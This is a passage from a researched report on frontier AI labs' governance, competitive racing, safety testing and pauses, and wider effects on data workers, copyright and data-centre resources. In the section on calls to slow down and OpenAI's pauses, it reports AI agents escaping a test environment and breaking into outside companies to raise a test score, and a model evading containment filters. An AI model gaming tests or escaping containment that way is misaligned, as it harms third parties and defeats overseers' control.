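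On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims. The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form covered only the time limit and that the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. The jury did not explain its reasoning, but Musk had discussed a for-profit in 2017 and read the capped-profit announcement before its release in 2019, so he could not easily claim that the idea surprised him in 2024.

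The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, but it did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had broken it. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer interviewed by Axios, said this left unanswered the central question of how free a non-profit is to restructure after making commitments to its donors and the public.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called the judge a "terrible activist" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 26 May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). An appeal on the time limit would not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, because even if Musk won, another court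 would first have to hear the claims that the jury never reached.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders tried to regain the independence they had given up by selling the company to Google. Olson describes several years of talks with Google about a new legal structure. One version was a "global interest company", which would have had its own board and a duty to the public. The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to any of the plans.

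DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they asked their owner, which already had full control, to give some of it up. The company lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. OpenAI's non-profit, by contrast, owned its company and could set terms for new investors.

The ban on military work did not last either. DeepMind's founders had made it a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014, and in 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

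Anthropic's founders knew what had happened to OpenAI's safeguards, and perhaps the other lab's, and tried to build theirs in early. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, consists of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets them elect some of the directors. The number they could elect was to grow in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within about four years.

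A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wanted a way to correct mistakes, but shareholders could also use this power to undo the arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much investor pressure the trust could survive, especially now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares.

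The events of November 2023 suggest a further limit on the trust's power. The trustees can replace directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but neither group can stop employees from leaving for a competitor. The trust has not faced a public confrontation of that kind.

### Betrayal, adaptation or a promise with no content

The three readings of OpenAI's history are easier to compare promise by promise.

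| Promise | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from the need for a financial return | 2015 | OpenAI took on investors in 2019 |
| Stopping to assist a safer project close to AGI | 2018 | OpenAI has not used it and left it out of its 2026 principles |
| Giving the non-profit all value above capped returns | 2019 | OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in 2025 |
| Control by the non-profit | 2019 | It survives in law, but the board failed to enforce it in 2023 |
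| AGI that benefits all of humanity | 2018 | Nobody can test this yet |

OpenAI was accused of betraying its mission before Musk sued. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the lab's "valiant stand" against corporate control with its acceptance of $1 billion from Microsoft. In April 2025 twelve former employees told the court that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit roots. Musk is poorly placed to make this accusation because he wanted a for-profit himself, with more control for one man than OpenAI's leaders ever gave Microsoft. But OpenAI made its promises to the public as well as to Musk, and the attorneys general, who represent the public's interest in charities, insisted that the non-profit keep control.

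OpenAI's defence is that it would otherwise have become irrelevant. Its lawyers told the jury that it had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind. This is persuasive for 2019, when the billions on offer came from investors rather than donors, and the structure that OpenAI chose kept the non-profit in charge and gave it the largest gains. The defence is weaker for 2025, when OpenAI already had one of the most popular products in the world and had raised tens of billions of dollars under the old structure. Investors were still pushing for the change. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could have cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. But OpenAI needed that much because it was trying to stay ahead of companies with far more money.

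"Necessary" in this defence therefore means necessary for staying at the frontier, which the Charter does require. But the Charter also says OpenAI would rather give up than run a reckless race, and Brockman had written the same to Musk. A lab with both commitments needs a point at which it would choose to fall behind, and OpenAI never named one it could reach while still competitive. Its defenders can answer that by dropping out, a lab loses its influence and leaves the work to less careful people. Anthropic gives much the same reason for building frontier models. But this answer justifies staying in the race under almost any conditions, which the promise to stop was meant to prevent.

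OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity is too vague to break. A lab could give its models away, sell them or keep them private, and claim each time that humanity would eventually benefit. But the founders gave the mission content by turning it into narrower promises about money, control and racing. Most of those promises were broken or withdrawn.

It is fairly accurate to call the changes of 2019 adaptation. The critics have the better case about what followed, because by 2025 OpenAI was giving up the protections it had offered in 2019 as the reason to trust it with investors' money. Their claim that the founders never meant what they promised is weaker. In 2017, two of the founders risked losing Musk, their largest donor, to keep him from controlling AGI, and in 2023 the board dismissed a chief executive it did not trust. Both times the people who objected were acting on the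 mission. In 2017 OpenAI was small enough to carry on without Musk's money, but by 2023 it depended on Microsoft's computers and on employees who owned valuable shares, and the objectors lost within a week.

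## Effects on how the labs test, publish and release models

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer project because it feared that the late stages of AI development would become a race with no time for precautions. Critics think a milder version of that race is already under way, and they blame competition for the labs' secrecy, shorter safety tests and weaker promises. A lab can have other reasons for each of these, so the best evidence is a document in which the lab names competition as the cause.

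### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety a team would give up to finish first. They wrote the paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute three months before Google bought DeepMind.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team therefore doesn't mind which team succeeds if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

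The easiest case to follow is public information, in which every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and has chosen safety level s.

1. If the second team holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. This is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
2. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so racing is worth about s − Δ.
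3. The second team gains nothing by racing as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to win as safely as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. Holding back is then worth as much to the second team (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) as racing (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3). If the leader raised safety to 0.6, holding back would be worth 0.36 and racing 0.4, so the second team would race.

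Armstrong and colleagues also average over every possible lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |

Adding a third team makes a disaster more likely, as critics of OpenAI's founding feared. But among three hostile teams, reducing enmity to 0.4 lowers the risk more than removing one team does.

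Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 knew nothing about either team's capability, the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 67. Without that information, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, as a leader with a rival close behind can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible, because secrecy may reduce the pressure on labs that are competing without an agreement, while labs that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the others are doing so.

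The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one winner and one attempt, that every precaution slows a team by the same amount, and that all the teams agree on the risks and dislike one another equally. It also leaves out regulators, customers and employees, who could punish a careless team. Real labs keep competing after each release, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful because it shows that a team that wants to avoid disaster may still accept a high risk of it, because a rival would otherwise win.

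People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's previous choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. The experiment supports the general idea rather than the formula of the 2013 model, in which the leader ends up taking the risk. Volunteers in a game also have much less at stake than a company.

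### Why the labs publish less

OpenAI first withheld a language model over safety concerns in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2 and said that people might use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. Competition is a poor explanation for the delay, since OpenAI had no language product to protect and gave the full model away that November.

By March 2023, OpenAI gave competition as well as safety as a reason to withhold details of its models. Its 98-page GPT-4 report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of AI companies' transparency, quotes the passage to explain why OpenAI scored zero for disclosing the amount of training data. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI kept the details secret primarily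 because "it is simply a competitive environment" and the company did not want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable.

In his 2016 email to Musk, Sutskever wanted to share less for the sake of safety, but by 2023 OpenAI's main concern was commercial rivals. OpenAI's admission of this is strong evidence, because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

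A month earlier, Dean had also given competition as the reason for Google's tighter publication rules.

It is less clear that secrecy made the labs more dangerous. Alexander had worried that openness would let careless developers copy the labs' work, and keeping GPT-4's design private made that harder. But outside researchers could no longer check how OpenAI had built the model, so they had to rely more on the company's own tests.

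### Shorter tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed safety tests of its new GPT-4o model in about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The company had presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests competition influenced the date but doesn't prove it.

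The Financial Times published a broader report on 11 April 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that testers also had fewer resources. GPT-4 had received six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", and reports that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. These articles all rely on the Financial Times story, so they don't independently confirm one another.

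OpenAI gave its best reply four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, and an update to an existing model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. A few days of testing is therefore not directly comparable to GPT-4's six months. But the reply doesn't address the testers' complaint about resources, and automated tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

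Competition probably shortened the tests, but that is harder to establish than its effect on secrecy. The journalists described OpenAI as hurrying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI described a technical change that let it release models faster, but didn't explain why it had to release them as soon as it could. Rivalry is the most obvious reason.

### Safety promises that depend on competitors

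In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause.

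OpenAI reasons that once one dangerous system is available, a second adds less danger than the first. That may be true in a particular case, but every lab can use the same argument. Armstrong and colleagues warned of this kind of "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions would slow this effect, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

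Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed an earlier commitment to pause. The 2023 version had tied safeguards to what a model could do. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it also implied that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to stop development and release until adequate protections were ready.

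Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

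Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require new safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive and took so long that newer models replaced the ones being studied. Governments had moved slowly on safety. A single company might also be unable to build some of the protections Anthropic expected to need, such as security against the most capable spy agencies.

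These statements are weaker evidence than Sutskever's. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise has good reason to blame its competitors, and Anthropic's own sales depended on keeping up. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and left others free to race ahead, had "not yet arisen". It was responding to what competitors might do, which is enough to count as racing.

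In the new policy Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it does.
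- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff or to double the pace of AI progress. The first promise closely resembles the 2013 model, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. None of the three promises covers a close contest with one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but does not promise one.

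### Can rivalry raise standards?

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer. It says this partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI agrees that the companies' voluntary policies laid the foundation for those laws.

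This is Anthropic's assessment of its own success, and the timing doesn't show whether the other labs copied it or responded to the same public concern. Still, competitors adopted a practice that looked expensive and that no law yet required. Anthropic says it could put the safeguards of that period in place alone and at reasonable cost. A race to the top is easiest under those conditions, and Anthropic weakened its promise because it doubted they would last.

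Labs also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety. When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, it had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. The head of a safety non-profit told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. If he was right, fear of losing staff to other employers pushed OpenAI towards caution. Under the 2013 model's assumptions, a team can't lose staff this way.

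### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so. He incorporated xAI the same month. No major lab paused. Within weeks Google had merged its two AI groups and Anthropic was seeking money for a far more capable model. Competition gave the labs a reason to refuse, but their leaders may also have thought that models slightly better than GPT-4 were not dangerous.

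By 2026 labs were asking for help to slow down. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a security test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into two outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face.

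A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause.

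The employees also wrote in their open letter that the labs faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is the broadest admission that competition makes caution difficult, because it came from more than a thousand people at rival companies. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said in a statement that progress might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

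### OpenAI's pauses

Three weeks later OpenAI showed that a lab could slow down alone, at least briefly. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The announcement does not mention competitors. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

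Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, which one would not expect from either the July letter or the 2013 model. The exception was limited, though, because OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale and a two-week slowdown put little of its position at risk.

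OpenAI paused training again after 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) links this pause to a research model that had found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. Training and evaluation of the most capable models resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

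On the same day, 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Don't Worry About the Vase lists a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among November's releases. OpenAI accepted the delay while Anthropic and Google were releasing new models. In each of these cases, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong in its own tests or systems, so a visible failure seems to have been more effective than a general warning at overcoming competitive pressure.

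### A slowdown in court

In early September, Altman also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement would be difficult. OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription because it was short of computing power, so slowing down may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

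In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) also lists Nadella as a supporter and notes that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had objected two days earlier.

Competition law made it harder to turn this agreement into a plan. Amodei suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated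 antitrust laws* (2026).

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. They claim the companies illegally agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite the July letter and the public replies to Amodei. Huamani reports that they accept each company's right to slow down for safety on its own, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

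The plaintiffs and the labs disagree about whether competition makes AI safer. The plaintiffs think rivalry keeps each company responsible for its own conduct, while the signatories of the July letter think it prevents any one company from slowing down for long. Armstrong and colleagues agree with the signatories and suggest that teams could escape a dangerous race through an agreement, which the plaintiffs say the law forbids. A few public messages of support are weak evidence of a binding deal, but a lawsuit can discourage detailed talks between labs even if it fails.

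The companies made their next commitments to the government rather than to one another. On 29 September they joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to establish minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Nvidia may have been able to accept these measures because they concern oversight rather than speed.

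If every lab has to pay for auditors, the expense puts none of them at a disadvantage, and auditors could eventually give the labs a trusted way to check on one another. But a voluntary agreement does little to restrain a lab that thinks it is falling behind. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for government measures that "shift incentives" as well as collective action by the labs.

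## Effects on workers, creators, universities and the public

Critics blame the race for harm to people outside the labs, such as the workers who label training data and the authors whose books the labs copied. Defenders credit it with cheaper products that more people can use. Each effect could come from AI in general, the size of the models, or labs rushing to compete. To tell these causes apart, it helps to ask whether the effect began before the labs were competing and whether an unhurried lab would have produced it too.

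### Data workers in Kenya

GPT-3 was hard to sell because it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text, learned from the web. OpenAI wanted to filter out such text with a second model, trained to recognise it from examples that people had labelled. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to be labelled by Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. OpenAI has confirmed that the resulting filter became part of ChatGPT.

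The main account of this work is Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), which draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people labelled the text and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful.

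Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages a shift, that pay after tax ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, that workers could see a therapist at any time, and that the $12.50 also covered its premises, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said pay and counselling were Sama's responsibility. The low end of Sama's own pay range was below the $1.52 minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at the time, although that minimum is probably before tax.

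Sama's best defence is a randomised trial described in J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Researchers working with Sama divided 1,115 young people from poor parts of Nairobi into three groups. One received Sama's training and a referral for a job there, one received only the training, and one received neither. After two and a half years, the referred group earned 37 per cent more than the group that received neither, and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Training alone did not raise earnings, so the gain came from the jobs.

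The trial is good evidence that a job at Sama paid better than the alternatives. But it ran from 2017 to 2020, before the OpenAI contracts. The jobs involved tasks such as tagging images, so the trial did not measure the effect of reading about abuse all day.

Technology companies outsource disturbing work like this to places where wages are low and jobs are scarce, which explains the workers' low pay better than competition does. Facebook's moderators at Sama earned as little as $1.50 an hour for similar work. OpenAI could have afforded to pay more. It says the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling the workers' take-home pay would have cost at most another $24,000, and Microsoft had agreed that year to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI.

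Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had instead blamed bad publicity about the Facebook contract. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs.

In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama. About 200 former Facebook moderators sued the same year and want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to the Associated Press (2026). Sama told the news agency that it had paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

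Pay and conditions seem to have improved little. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), the secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes annotating pornography for eight hours a day and then impersonating sex chatbots in a second job. Workers often earn a few dollars a day, and the association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements.

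Many of the jobs have also gone. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. In November it was closing down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo (2026) in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Vota (2026), who had once promoted this kind of work as a way out of poverty, points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that workers in the trial left Sama one at a time while it was hiring. Nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in one city in the same month. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing companies, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

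Rivalry between labs can make data-labelling jobs less secure. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, after Scale made a deal with Meta. A labelling company can see what its customers are trying to teach their models, so a lab has good reason to leave one with ties to a competitor.

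### Books, news and copyright

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 7,000 unpublished books in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of language models. Copying was therefore part of the training method before the race began, but larger models needed far more text. By October 2025 creators and publishers had filed 51 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025).

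Creators complain that companies took their work without permission or payment and now sell products that compete with it. The companies rely on fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors. The two that have mattered most in the AI cases are whether the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and how much it harms the market for the original.

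| Case | Ruling on fair use | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Training a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material was not fair use | An appeals court heard arguments in June 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta's training was fair use on the evidence in that case | The parties are still litigating other claims |
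| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None by early November 2026 | Both sides have asked the judge to decide |

The Ross ruling came first, and Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as an early sign of how courts might apply fair use to AI. The ruling is a limited guide to the chatbot cases because Ross was building a search tool for lawyers, not a model that writes. The judge called the legal questions hard when he sent them to the appeals court, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*.

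In June 2025 two judges in California ruled in cases about models that generate text. Both sided with the company on training, but for different reasons. Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's training transformative. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, thought such training would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution. Meta won because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of that harm. In the summary *AI Copyright*, law professor Contreras (2026) attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

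The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* explains that Anthropic won on training but still faced damages for downloading millions of pirated books. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, or about $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 works in the settlement. A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion agreement on 20 July 2026, calling it the largest copyright class settlement in history, according to the National Law Review. It comes to about $3,100 a work before legal fees, which is a large sum for many authors, but the total is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares four months later.

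The New York Times case, filed in December 2023, could matter more. The newspaper and the other publishers say OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works. They object that OpenAI and Microsoft want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The US government has sided with the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, Law360 reports in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

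On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published extracts from that filing and 19 others that supported the company. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which supports neither side. Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The distinction is sensible, because readers who get a copy of an article have less reason to visit the newspaper, while training alone gives them nothing to read.

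It is hard to measure how much AI has cost creators. For example, Techweez's *Getty Images Files for Bankruptcy as AI Disrupts Stock Photography* (2026) links the picture agency's troubles to AI image generators, but Getty also had billions of dollars of debt to restructure.

Haste helps to explain why Anthropic pirated books. In his ruling, Alsup wrote that the company could have bought them but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic downloaded them in 2021 and 2022, soon after its founders left OpenAI believing that competing would cost more the longer they waited. It later bought printed books and scanned them, which Alsup found lawful. Large models created the demand for millions of books, but a more patient lab could have obtained them legally. Even a company with no competitors, though, would have been tempted to pirate books to save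 money.

### Electricity and water

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or just under 3 per cent. Much of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as video and online shopping. The agency attributed almost half of the expected growth to servers with specialised chips, which companies buy mainly for AI.

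Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, is the best-known critic of alarm about these figures. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he argues that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources and compares ChatGPT prompts with microwaving a burrito. A single prompt does use little energy, but a global average is little help in judging the effect on a town whose grid or reservoir has to supply a very large new customer. Communities across the United States are asking for moratoriums on new centres.

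Masley also found the error in Hao's book concerning the water use of Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile. The government document Hao had relied on gave the town's water use in cubic metres but labelled the figure as litres, making it 1,000 times too small. Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation. Google stated in its filing that the centre could take up to 169 litres of drinking water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. That is about 4.5% more than the roughly 5.10 billion litres the town's 88,000 residents used in 2019.

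Dividing by the population would have exposed the mistake, as Hao has acknowledged. The wrong unit implied that each resident used about 0.16 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass of water. The correct figure is about 159 litres. WIRED (2025) reports that Hao thanked Masley for raising the problem.

Masley and Hao still disagree about the right comparison. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the centre's use at 22 per cent of the town's, or 3 per cent of the municipal system that supplies it. Hao uses the maximum that Google could draw, because there is no agreed discount for a centre that has not been built and because operators can later ask for more. Both figures can be reasonable if readers know that hers is an upper limit and his is an estimate of typical use.

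Hao corrected a second passage, in which she had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027 (about 4 to 6 trillion litres). The researchers she cited had estimated water use, which counts all the water that data centres and power stations take in. Consumption, which is much smaller, counts only the water they do not return, mostly because it evaporates.

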